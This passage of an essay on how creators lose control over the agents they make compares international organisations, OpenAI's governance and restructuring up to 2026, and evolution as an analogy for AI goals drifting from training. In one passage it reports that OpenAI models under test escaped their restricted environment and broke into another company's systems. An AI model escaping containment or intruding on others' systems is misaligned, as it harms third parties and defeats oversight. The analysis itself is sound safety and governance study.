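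Governments could ignore this group or try to replace it, but they could no longer treat the subject as a purely domestic matter. The Reagan administration preferred to replace it, and in 1987 proposed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The administration negotiated the panel's design with the staff of the two UN bodies and left other governments out.

The result was a compromise. The United States could withhold its own contribution, but this would do less damage because the two UN bodies paid part of the costs. According to Busby, government delegates go through the summary of each report line by line but have no such say over the much longer reports that scientists write. Five years after the panel began, its first chairman persuaded it to replace government officials with scientists in all its working groups, including the one the United States led.

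In 2002, President George W. Bush's administration refused to nominate the panel's American chairman for a second term, after lobbyists complained that he had not softened its reports. American diplomats campaigned abroad for an Indian economist instead. He won, and promptly criticised American environmental policy. Johnson counts this as a failed intervention. It did not change the panel's message, but the administration did remove the man it objected to, so the principal had some power.

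Johnson also mentions that the panel's scientists had resisted pressure from the other side. The Clinton administration wanted to report only the upper half of the predicted range of warming, which would have exaggerated the danger. If governments wanted an honest account of the science, the panel was better able to give one because no single government could dictate what it wrote.

### Whether the staff were the cause

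Organisations designed by international staff might have weaker controls for reasons unrelated to the staff. Governments that care little about a subject may both leave the design to others and neglect oversight. *Organizational Progeny* acknowledges that governments guard security matters closely and tend to design security organisations alone. The journal article *Looking beyond States* likewise links the staff's opportunities to how capable states are and how much they care about the issue.

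Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose staff designed 10 of the 100 organisations on subjects that governments care about, and 60 of the 100 on subjects they care less about. Suppose also that governments hold yearly meetings for 90% of the first hundred and 40% of the second, regardless of who designed them. Then 47% of the staff-designed organisations would have yearly meetings, compared with 75% of the others, even though the staff had no effect on whether meetings were held.

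Johnson tried to rule this out. According to Busby, she controlled for whether an organisation dealt with security or technical matters, and compared organisations that were alike in other measured respects. That removes part of the problem, but it is difficult to measure how much a government cared about something decades ago. The two climate bodies offer a different kind of check, because they dealt with the same subject in the same few years. The one that UN staff launched without governments was more independent than the one they negotiated with Washington, which fits Johnson's explanation, though this is only one pair.

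When a subject is difficult, governments may also need experts to design an organisation and need that organisation to be independent. A government that needs scientists to plan a climate panel probably needs them to write the panel's reports too, and will find the reports less useful if officials can rewrite them.

### When governments want less control

The International Energy Agency (IEA) shows most directly how a control on an organisation can fail to bind the organisations it creates. During the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the Netherlands and other states asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of rich countries, to release oil from a stockpile. The release needed unanimous consent, and France and Britain refused. The members considered changing the rule, but that also needed unanimous consent. So in 1974 most of them worked with OECD staff to design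 the IEA, which could decide by majority.

The veto that bound the OECD therefore did not bind the agency it helped to create, as the fifth step predicts. But most of the governments involved had wanted to escape the veto. The staff also protected their own interests by securing the OECD head's right to nominate the agency's director. The change was only partly a loss of control, because each government gave up the power to stop the agency, but governments as a group gained an organisation that could act.

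"States" are not a single principal in other cases either. In the late 1940s and 1950s, UN officials encouraged poor countries to use their votes in the General Assembly to demand a development agency that the powerful countries had refused. The poor countries may have gained the control that the powerful ones lost. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2024) argue in *A Political Economy of International Organizations* that a successful design has to limit the influence of powerful states so that the other members will stay. In their model, the staff's recommendations still favour the most powerful member, even though the staff's aims differ from that member's. An organisation can thus look independent on all four of Johnson's measures and still favour the United States.

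Weaker control can be an improvement, as with the Ford Foundation's change of course. Johnson (2016) points out in *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations* that independence can have benefits, since governments often disagree or do not know what they want, and international staff may represent ordinary people's priorities better than national officials do. Lall goes further in *Making International Institutions Work* and rejects the picture of "runaway bureaucracies". He finds that the most serious threat to an institution's performance comes from states that use it for their own narrow interests.

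### Money, exit and closure

Busby admires Johnson's research but finds her claim that governments are "losing control" unpersuasive. They can withhold money from an organisation, work through a different one, or replace its leaders and rules. His best example is the Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and which international officials also helped to create. Its board gives outsiders an even larger role than the board of UNAIDS does. In 2011 the fund's own audits found that recipients had diverted modest sums. Under American pressure, the board put a general manager in charge of administration, the executive director resigned, and the former head of the American government's AIDS programme took over.

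Busby also contrasts the climate panel, which only advises, with the secretariat of the UN climate treaty, which organises the talks where governments make decisions. Governments have controlled that secretariat very tightly. He suspects that Johnson's cases involve too little money and power to show what governments do when more is at stake. If he is right, the staff are free only until someone powerful objects. That limit is reassuring only where a government can notice the problem in time and still has something the organisation needs.

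Governments also use gentler methods. Johnson notes that rich countries increasingly specify how the money they give is to be used, which restores some of the control they lost over general budgets. The political scientist Duncan Snidal and his colleagues found that the creation of formal organisations has levelled off, while states turn to informal ones such as the G20. These have no permanent secretariat, so they have no staff who might design the next organisation.

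Leaving is a limited remedy, because a government that leaves stops paying and taking part but the organisation generally carries on without it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that one in six withdrawals is followed by the organisation's death, but that a single state's departure is unlikely to cause it. The remaining members usually adapt or unite behind the organisation.

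Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died, although Johnson wrote in *An Abdication of Global Governance?* that international institutions "rarely die". Dijkstra and colleagues (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, cite a similar count of 200 out of 534, and mention research on "zombie" organisations that survive without achieving much. Neither count separates the organisations that staff designed from those that states designed alone, so we can't tell from them whether staff-designed organisations are harder to close. The closures do raise a doubt about Johnson's 65%, because she sampled only organisations that still existed. If staff-designed organisations last longer than others, their share of all organisations ever founded is smaller than 65%.

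Johnson's larger worry is the length of the chain in which voters delegate to governments, governments to international organisations, and those organisations to others that they helped to design. She did not test whether control weakens further with each new generation, because international organisations began creating others only in the 1940s and have mostly produced one or two generations so far. Her data therefore cannot show how far an AI's aims might drift over many generations of agents.

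As a remedy, she proposes writing rules into the charters of new organisations about whether and when their staff may help design others. They resemble the ban on subagents that Armstrong found hard to define. Her rules should be easier to apply, since a new intergovernmental organisation needs member states and usually a founding document. But the advisory group that pushed the US government into proposing the climate panel had no governments behind it, so a rule about intergovernmental organisations might not have covered it.

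## OpenAI's attempt to bind itself to its founding purpose

John Olin expected his foundation to drift, so he had his trustees spend all its money and close it. The founders of OpenAI, the organisation behind ChatGPT, also expected pressure on their purpose. Nobody knew how long their task would take, so a closing date was no use to them, and they relied instead on rules about who could own and direct the organisation.

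Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. The nonprofit now controls a company that investors valued at $852 billion in 2026. The second step of the subagent argument is that an agent's conduct departs from what its creator wanted. OpenAI is another test of this step because its founders tried to prevent such a departure.

### A charity that builds AI

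*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, quotes the purpose in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. The nonprofit would fund AI research to produce technology that "will benefit the public", and would seek to make that technology open source "when applicable".

The founders chose a nonprofit partly so that they could control the technology without a duty to maximise profit. Shareholders elect the directors of an ordinary company and can sue them. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purposes. OpenAI's directors could therefore delay a profitable product without wronging any owner. But typically only the directors themselves and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties.

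In 2018 OpenAI added a charter of principles for its work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI expected to need substantial resources, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and other stakeholders. It also made the unusual commitment that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping.

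The legal purpose was almost as broad as the Ford Foundation's "public welfare", but the commitment to stop competing and assist a rival was much more specific. It could require OpenAI to give up the race when winning was worth most. It also let OpenAI, which had the most to lose, judge whether a rival was close enough and safe enough for the commitment to apply.

### A limit on profits

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), though Fortune (2025) puts the figure at around $45 million. The founders came to believe they needed far more to compete. In 2019 they created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell equity to investors and give it to employees. The nonprofit's board remained in charge of both organizations.

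The founders added several protections. Investors agreed to cap their returns at a hundred times what they put in, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. The partnership agreement put the charitable purpose ahead of profit, and OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI also promised that licences for AGI would benefit the nonprofit and the rest of humanity instead of the investors.

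A limit this high did little to reduce the everyday pressure for profit, because an investor whose stake has grown twentyfold gains as much from the next dollar of profit as one with no limit. The cap would change who received the money only if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful.

Early in 2023 Microsoft invested $10 billion, more than 200 times what Musk had given. Much of it probably came as credits for Microsoft's computers, which OpenAI needed to train and run its models.

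### The board dismisses Altman

The nonprofit's strongest control was its board's power to dismiss the chief executive. The directors used it in November 2023, when they fired Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with them. One of them later said the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission", and that the mission came first.

Employees threatened to resign en masse, and Microsoft assured them that it had jobs for all of them. Outside investors began to withdraw from a deal that would have let employees sell some of their shares, and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. Within days the board reinstated Altman, and most of the directors who had fired him left. By August 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy, Adam D'Angelo was the only one of those directors still on the board.

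The board still had the legal power it was supposed to have. No court had overruled the directors, and no investor had the votes to do so. But using that power might have destroyed the organisation. If the directors had held out, many employees could have continued the same work at Microsoft, where no charity would have controlled it. A director who cared only about the mission could therefore reasonably have decided to give way.

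The power to dismiss or shut down an agent is therefore less useful when the creator depends on the agent's continued work. OpenAI's directors needed the people who opposed them, whereas the polio foundation's donors could stop giving without losing anything they needed.

### Money and labour as sources of power

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* borrows the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use it for the tendency of public companies to abandon social aims under market pressure. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a responsible company and run it more profitably and less responsibly. Small shareholders know that their individual decisions will hardly affect the outcome, so they sell even if they would prefer the company to stay as it is. Directors who want to keep control therefore make the company more profitable before a bidder can.

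OpenAI had protected itself well against this danger, since investors couldn't elect its directors. But it had given large financial stakes to employees and to Microsoft, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". Like shareholders, they could gain enormously from growth, but they also supplied things that OpenAI could not replace. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. An employee share sale that closed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

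OpenAI could hardly have avoided this. A young company seldom has enough cash for rare skills and enormous amounts of computing, and banks are reluctant to lend to it, so it pays with a share of future profits. To get the capital their goal required, the founders gave its suppliers a reason to oppose the controls and the means to defeat them.

The chapter presents its account of November 2023 as speculation, and the evidence is compatible with other motives. Employees may have trusted Altman more than the directors, or thought that dismissing him endangered the mission. Shares help to explain why employees might resist a board that put safety before growth, but their resistance succeeded because they were hard to replace. Engineers on fixed salaries, with no shares, could also have threatened to leave, because rivals were eager to hire them.

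### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. The nonprofit would have received a significant stake but lost control of the business. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in the states where OpenAI operates and is incorporated, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control.

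The new structure took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group.

| Control | From 2019 | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | At most 100 times the investment | No limit |
| The nonprofit's share | Everything above the limits | 26% of the stock at the start, with more if the share price rises enough |
| Choice of directors | The nonprofit's board governs the business | The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
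| Directors' duty | Charitable purpose before profit | The mission alone on safety and security, and a balance of interests on other matters |
| Outside supervision | The attorneys general's general powers over charities | The same powers and a set of specific commitments |

The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the start. Microsoft held slightly more stock, roughly 27%, but had no say in appointing directors. The foundation's share has since fallen to about 22.5% as OpenAI issued new stock. At the $852 billion valuation reported in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, that smaller share was worth about $192 billion.

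Whether the foundation gained or lost financially depends on how much money OpenAI makes. Suppose, for simplicity, that the old limits would have allowed investors $1 trillion in total before the foundation received anything. If OpenAI made $500 billion for its owners, the foundation would have received nothing under the old rules, but its 26% stake would bring it $130 billion. If OpenAI made $10 trillion, the foundation would have received $9 trillion under the old rules, but its stake would bring it $2.6 trillion. It would receive the same amount under either arrangement if OpenAI made about $1.35 trillion.

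This leaves out the foundation's right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Those shares would recover part of the difference. But the foundation gave up the most in the case the cap was meant for, in which AI made a few owners immensely rich.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The California Attorney General (2025) recorded the state's terms in a memorandum signed on 27 October. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board.

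The foundation must also give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control. The state can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review such a change. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent.

These terms are evidence that the founders' choice to start a charity still mattered. If they had started an ordinary company, the attorneys general would have had no charity to protect and much less reason to intervene. As with Franklin's loan funds, an outside body with no claim on the money enforced part of the plan after the people in charge wanted to change it.

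The attorney general had other interests. The memorandum's first term keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California, and its preamble mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year for the state's economy. The British government likewise profited from the East India Company's power while supposed to restrain it. California also relied entirely on information from OpenAI and its advisers, which is a common source of agency loss.

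Another weakness is that the foundation's board can decide to give up the foundation's special voting shares. At the time of the restructuring, everyone on that board except the committee's chair also sat on the company's board. If those directors failed to protect the mission at the company, it would therefore be up to them, as foundation directors, to remove themselves from the company's board.

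### Fulfilment or abandonment

OpenAI regards the changes as a new way to pursue the same purpose. It argues in *Our structure* that the new form lets it raise capital and keep talented people while retaining the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The foundation still controls the company, has the same mission, and receives more money as the company grows. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyers argued that it had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind.

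The argument about capital is strong if the mission requires OpenAI to build AGI itself. But the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and the charter's stop-and-assist commitment allows for someone else to build it. If OpenAI could serve its mission through safety research, advising governments or helping a careful rival, it might need much less capital. People who believe AGI will be safer if OpenAI builds it first will see the restructuring as necessary, while those who doubt this will think OpenAI has put building AGI ahead of the mission it was meant to serve.

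Ebrahim (2026), a professor at Tufts University, objects that the company's board decides how to weigh the public interest against other interests, and what to report about it. He also pointed out to Fortune (2026) that neither organisation's mission mentions safety, which makes it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. When OpenAI announced the restructuring, it explained that the words and approach had changed to serve the same goal. The certificate's original purpose did not mention safety either, so the 2025 conditions are more explicit about safety than the founding document.

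Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates, fought the original proposal. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on that proposal. Both judgements seem right. The founders wanted a laboratory that did not need to make money, and OpenAI is now a business that makes money for investors, though a charity can overrule it on safety. This is a large departure, but it would have been larger without the founders' precautions.

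### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. The next year he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, first in California state court and then in federal court. At the trial, which opened in April 2026, his lawyer told the jury that the two men, with Microsoft's help, "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyer replied that they were in court because Musk "didn't get his way". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk wanted damages, funding for OpenAI's charitable work, and Altman's removal from the board.

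The central question was whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, a binding duty to use the money for the purpose he had in mind. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring immediately, but indicated she would be inclined to block it if such a trust existed. OpenAI (2025) argued that there was no trust and that Musk had no right to enforce one. According to a later filing by OpenAI (2026), Musk had also told the court that the attorneys general might never approve the restructuring. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to it.

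On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, and the judge accepted it. According to Fortune (2026), she told the court that so much evidence supported the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

The jury answered only the questions about time limits. It did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, whether Microsoft had helped it do so (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*), or whether Musk had forfeited his case by trying to hire away OpenAI's employees, as OpenAI claimed. The Decoder (2026) quotes Musk's response that the only question was when the defendants had stolen the charity. He announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and no ruling had been reported by early December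 2026.

A time limit on suing is especially hard to meet when an institution changes gradually. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, took billions of dollars from Microsoft over several years, and removed the profit cap in 2025. At the first sign of change, a donor may have little evidence to show a court, and the deadline may pass while they wait for more.

### The first year under the new rules

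The Safety and Security Committee has used its powers. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified at Musk's trial that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had resisted. It is hard to tell from this whether the committee could win a serious dispute, because we don't know how long the delays lasted or what they cost.

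In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes an attack involving about 700 AI agents, which OpenAI took a week to trace to its own models. It found no public evidence that the committee had known about earlier warning signs or had its own staff to look for them. It rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions.

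The incident suggests that a part-time committee may not learn about a problem soon enough to use its powers. The East India Company's directors faced the same difficulty with distant employees, although OpenAI's directors and staff can talk to each other the same day. The incident is only weak evidence that directors put profit first, because people who care only about safety can also make bad mistakes.

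At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that ensures safety. In March 2026, the foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about half a percent of the value of its stake in the company. Making grants is the easier part of the foundation's job, because it does not require opposing the company that provides its wealth.

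The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company have become slightly more separate. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to its board and the safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings but has no vote. California's terms require that, within a year of the restructuring, a second "current" director serve only on the foundation's board. Christiano was a new appointment, so he meets that wording only if "current" refers to the deadline rather than the date of the agreement. Either way, his appointment serves the requirement's purpose, because he cannot vote on the company's board.

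The next pressure will come from the stock market. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public listing in June 2026, but *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman ruled out listing that year, citing the work still needed on safety. By December OpenAI had moved the listing to the first half of 2027. It was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected. The delay may reflect concern about safety, weak demand, or both.

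If the foundation keeps its special shares, public investors will not be able to take over the company in the way Hart and Zingales describe. Investors could still sell their shares when the safety committee delays a product, and a lower share price would reduce employees' pay and the value of the foundation's endowment.

### Designs that might hold better

Companies owned by foundations are common in parts of Europe. Research discussed in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* finds them relatively successful and suggests that they resist commercial pressure better when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers. OpenAI could adopt this separation simply by appointing more directors like Kolter and Christiano. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, uses a trust whose trustees elect a majority of the company's board. According to the chapter, however,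 shareholders would probably never sue trustees for allowing a profitable but unsafe strategy.

Other proposals would change what employees and investors gain from growth. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals, but such awards usually depend on about three years of results, and some dangers may take much longer to appear. The board measuring safety might also have drifted from the company's founding purpose.

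A company could instead borrow money on terms that penalise it for drifting from its mission. It would repay one kind of bond only if it failed to meet its social goals. Another kind would pay little interest but turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, which would reduce everyone else's stake. Either could fund salaries and computers, so the company would have less need to pay with equity.

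These bonds need buyers who will accept a lower return for the sake of the mission, and there may be too few such buyers to fund advanced AI. Employees and investors who think the dangers are exaggerated can also go to a competitor with fewer restrictions. The chapter therefore concludes that people who consider AI a serious threat should not leave the problem to companies' private arrangements.

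## Evolution and the making of human planners

OpenAI's founders wrote down what they wanted and made rules to protect it, whereas natural selection produced the human brain without anyone intending it. Under natural selection, inherited traits spread because their carriers leave more descendants, yet people now use their brains to make plans that reduce their number of descendants, such as taking a contraceptive pill.

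Writers on AI safety often treat this history as a warning. Natural selection favoured whatever was good at reproducing, and produced planners who care about music, friendship and dessert. AI training favours whatever scores well, so AI systems might also end up with aims that nobody chose. The comparison is relevant to the first two steps of the subagent argument, that an agent often works better than fixed instructions and that its behaviour departs from what its creator wanted.

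Biologists usually measure evolutionary success by inclusive fitness, which is how well an organism passes on its genes, both through its own offspring and through its effects on relatives. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can spread when rB > C, where C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number the relative gains, and r is the share of genes the two have in common by recent descent. For full siblings r is ½. An animal that gives up one offspring so that its full sister can raise three more therefore increases its inclusive fitness, because ½ × 3 is 1.5, and it can do this without understanding why.

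### How selection produced planning

Genes adjust to new conditions only over generations, but a brain can adjust within minutes. If a water hole dries up, an animal that can learn and plan will look for another, while one that follows a fixed inherited route will die, and its species will adapt only as better genes spread. Like the paid manager in the salmon example, an animal that can learn and plan notices setbacks and tries something else.

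Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares develop this idea in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its section *The Road to Wanting* compares systems of increasing flexibility. A thermostat keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever. The digger wasp is a little more flexible. She drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it outside while she inspects the burrow, and then comes out to fetch it. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He repeated this forty times with the same result. But in another colony of the same species, a wasp stopped repeating the inspection after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in.

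Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a beaver is more flexible still. If its first twigs are rotten and break, it can expect similar twigs to break and look for different ones. But planning and reflex can exist in the same animal. Another part of the supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, mentions studies in which beavers plugged holes when they heard running water but ignored leaks that people had made silent.

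These intermediate cases suggest that even a little planning is useful. Brains use a lot of energy, so Yudkowsky and Soares argue that mice would have kept brains the size of a spider's if flexibility brought no benefit until an animal reached human intelligence. On this view, selection produced planners gradually, because each small improvement in learning or prediction helped some animals survive.

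Selection favours a better planner only where the benefit outweighs the resources its brain uses, so the argument doesn't show that planning is always an advantage. Plants and bacteria flourish without brains, and most animals have small ones. But in lineages that faced varied and changing problems, selection produced substantial planning ability.

### Adaptation-executers

A squirrel hides nuts in autumn and eats some in winter. It probably doesn't know that this helps it reproduce, and it may not even foresee the winter. Squirrels with a slight urge to hide nuts survived more often than others, so the urge spread. Hiding nuts works well enough even though, in several studies, squirrels left more than 70% of their hidden nuts unrecovered.

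The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides called such creatures adaptation-executers, as opposed to fitness-maximisers. An adaptation-executer acts on drives that raised fitness in the past but does not aim at fitness. Yudkowsky brought the phrase into discussions of AI in a 2007 essay. Biologists had often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximise fitness. These models predicted a good deal of behaviour, but few biologists believed that an animal's brain contained that goal.

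Human taste works in the same way. Sweet food was usually nutritious for our ancestors, so a liking for sugar helped them survive. A direct desire for nutrition would have worked better, but our ancestors had to eat long before they had brains that could understand nutrition. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) calls such drives "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. An animal that dislikes bitterness spits out a possibly poisonous berry before it can kill the animal, so its sense of taste acts as a substitute for natural selection.

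A drive that evolved as a substitute for the goal of fitness can fail when conditions change. Factories now make food sweeter than anything our ancestors ate, and people who eat only what tastes best become ill. Contraception lets people have sex without reproducing. In both cases the drive remains, and people have used their intelligence to satisfy it in ways that no longer serve fitness.

Soares suggests a test of whether people really aim at fitness. Suppose you could die now and have your atoms rearranged into something that spread your genes as effectively as possible. A true fitness-maximiser would welcome the offer, but nearly everyone would find it horrible. He also points out that parents who love their children do not mainly value the children's DNA. If the children could move into computers and leave their genes behind, most parents would go on loving them. The common desire for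 children is closer to fitness than a taste for music is, but it is still a different goal from spreading genes.

### Two inferences

People conclude from this history that a strong search for whatever works tends to produce agents, and that the agents' goals will differ from the criterion that selected them. Someone can accept either conclusion without the other. For example, a developer might believe that training will produce capable agents, but that careful training will give them the intended goals.

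Evolution supports the first conclusion only in a limited sense, because it has no foresight. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky contrasts it with a human programmer, who can choose test cases, think abstractly about a problem and decide which changes are worth trying. Selection can act on a useful mutation only after the mutation has appeared. Brains persisted because animals with them had already done better, and no step in the process compared a plan that included a brain with one that did not.

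The AI planner in Armstrong's version of the argument does make that comparison. Evolution can show that agents are effective enough for even a blind process to produce them, which makes it more plausible that a planner with foresight would notice their advantages. It can't show that such a planner would choose to build one. Veedrac's story of a program-writing model is closer to evolution, because that model writes an agent only as a result of having been good at producing answers that work.

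Foresight could also count against building an agent. Natural selection works without foresight, so contraception could not influence it in advance. A planner, however, might predict that its agent would depart from the goals it was given, and so might choose a safer design. A planner that cared only about the chance of success might still accept the risk, as in the salmon example.

### More people, fewer births

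The growth of the human population can seem to refute the second conclusion. According to the economist Dean Spears on the podcast Clearer Thinking, there were fewer than 5 million people ten thousand years ago and 1 billion in 1800. There are now more than 8 billion. If evolution's criterion was to make copies of human genes, human planners have met it extremely well.

Birth rates give the opposite impression. Recent estimates put world fertility at about 2.3 children per woman or slightly less, close to the roughly 2.1 that would keep a population stable. Many rich countries are well below that level. Spears expects the world's population to shrink if birth rates keep falling. If women averaged 1.6 children and replacement took 2.1, each generation would be about 76% as large as the one before, and after five generations the population would be about a quarter of its original size.

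Jacob Cannell relies on population figures in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for an AI's abilities suddenly extending to new situations when its good behaviour does not. Cannell argues that humans went through such a leap and came out with a population more than ten thousand times that of a typical great ape. He judges by the outcome, so it doesn't matter to him that people seldom think about fitness. He adds that if intelligence commonly turned species against reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations built by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants that then died out.

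One critic replied that Cannell has the wrong criterion, because selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 10% more offspring than their neighbours, but also damages the shared food supply, which cuts everyone's offspring by 20% once the whole species has the gene. The gene will still spread to every member of the species, which is complete success by relative frequency. But each generation will then be 12% smaller than the last (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88), and the species may die out.

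Cannell answered that groups burdened with such genes lose out to other groups, so selection also works against the genes at a larger scale. His critic thought this effect was much weaker than competition within a species. The critic also objected to taking an extreme result of a search and declaring that the search had been for that result all along.

The relative-frequency definition better describes how selection works, but the dispute over definitions matters less than it seems, because we can't infer what individuals want from the size of their population. Another participant in the discussion suggested measuring success by total body mass, and noted that cattle then do even better than humans, because people breed them for food. That doesn't show that cows aim to increase the number of cows.

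The missing ruins are weak evidence too. As far as we know, only one species has developed advanced technology, and it has had reliable contraception for a very short time. We can't infer much from one case about how often such species die out. Cannell's argument does show that planners with their own aims need not ruin the results by the original criterion, at least for a long time. The Ford Foundation's defenders make a similar point about its grants.

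Some participants thought selection would eventually correct low birth rates, since people who want large families leave more descendants. Others replied that this takes many generations, while culture and technology change within one. Selection can also make this correction only because it continues to act on people, whereas developers who lost control of an AI system might have no further chance to select.

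### Does selection have a target?

Kaj Sotala makes a deeper objection in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, but the traits that selection favours keep changing. Some species of bacteria gain from making a toxin and its antidote, but gain from making neither when the toxin brings too little benefit to justify the resources it uses. Evolution therefore never trained humans steadily towards one goal. Someone training an AI to classify pictures would reward correct classification throughout, so on Sotala's view the AI should be more likely to do what its trainers selected it for.

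Mathematical work supports the idea that evolution does not simply maximise fitness. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reviews the standard theory before proposing his own. In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher proved that, without mutation, average fitness never falls, because each generation it rises by the variance in fitness divided by the average. If half a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 2, the average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the next generation's average is about 1.67.

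Mutation can undo this. Most mutations lower fitness, and their effect depends on how finely tuned an organism is. In a simple model with two traits, fitness follows a bell curve around its peak. If the peak is only about as wide as the size of a typical mutation, the population grows at 38% of the peak's height, because so many offspring land on the slopes. A peak half as high but ten times as wide supports growth at 45% of the taller peak's height, so the population on the lower peak outgrows the other. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

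One reply to Sotala was that the analogy doesn't need a fixed target. The Go program AlphaGo faced changing opponents in training, so a tactic that won games early might lose them later, although the aim of winning stayed the same. And people's behaviour is hard to predict from their past because some of their drives are abstract. Curiosity and fear of death are very old, but in the last few generations they have led people to eradicate smallpox, which required laboratories and international campaigns unlike anything before them.

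Sotala accepts a weak version of this argument, that an agent's behaviour may depart from its training by some unknown amount. He disputes the strong version, that the departure will be catastrophic by default, because our values still resemble those of our ancestors even where our actions do not. An ancient warrior would find much of modern life strange and contemptible but would understand why people wanted to end a disease.

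This reply is less comforting than it sounds. The warrior and the modern doctor resemble each other because they have nearly the same genes, but a developer who wants a system to share the developer's aims is more concerned with how closely each matches the criterion of fitness, and neither does. Sotala is right, though, that we can't infer from evolution alone how large the gap will be in AI, since a constant target might narrow it.

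### What genes build and what training builds

Steven Byrnes and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, object that evolution and AI training shape different things. Genes set up a brain that learns, with certain senses and certain experiences that feel good or bad. Most of what an adult knows and wants comes from what happens afterwards. AI training, by contrast, directly changes the internal numbers that determine the trained system's answers.

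On this view, the genome corresponds to the choices engineers make before training, such as the model's size and learning rule. Nobody expects those choices alone to give an AI good values. If evolution failed to produce brains that care about fitness, it failed at the harder task of instilling an abstract goal through the design of a learner, without control over what the learner would experience.

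Pope also compares the two timescales in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. The animals of one generation take many billions of learning steps during their lives. When they die, nearly all of that learning is lost, and only a slight change in the mix of genes remains. Humans avoided this loss by teaching their children, so knowledge could accumulate much faster than genes could change. Pope thinks human abilities rose suddenly because teaching prevented this loss. Since AI training never discarded its learning, he sees no reason to expect the same leap there.

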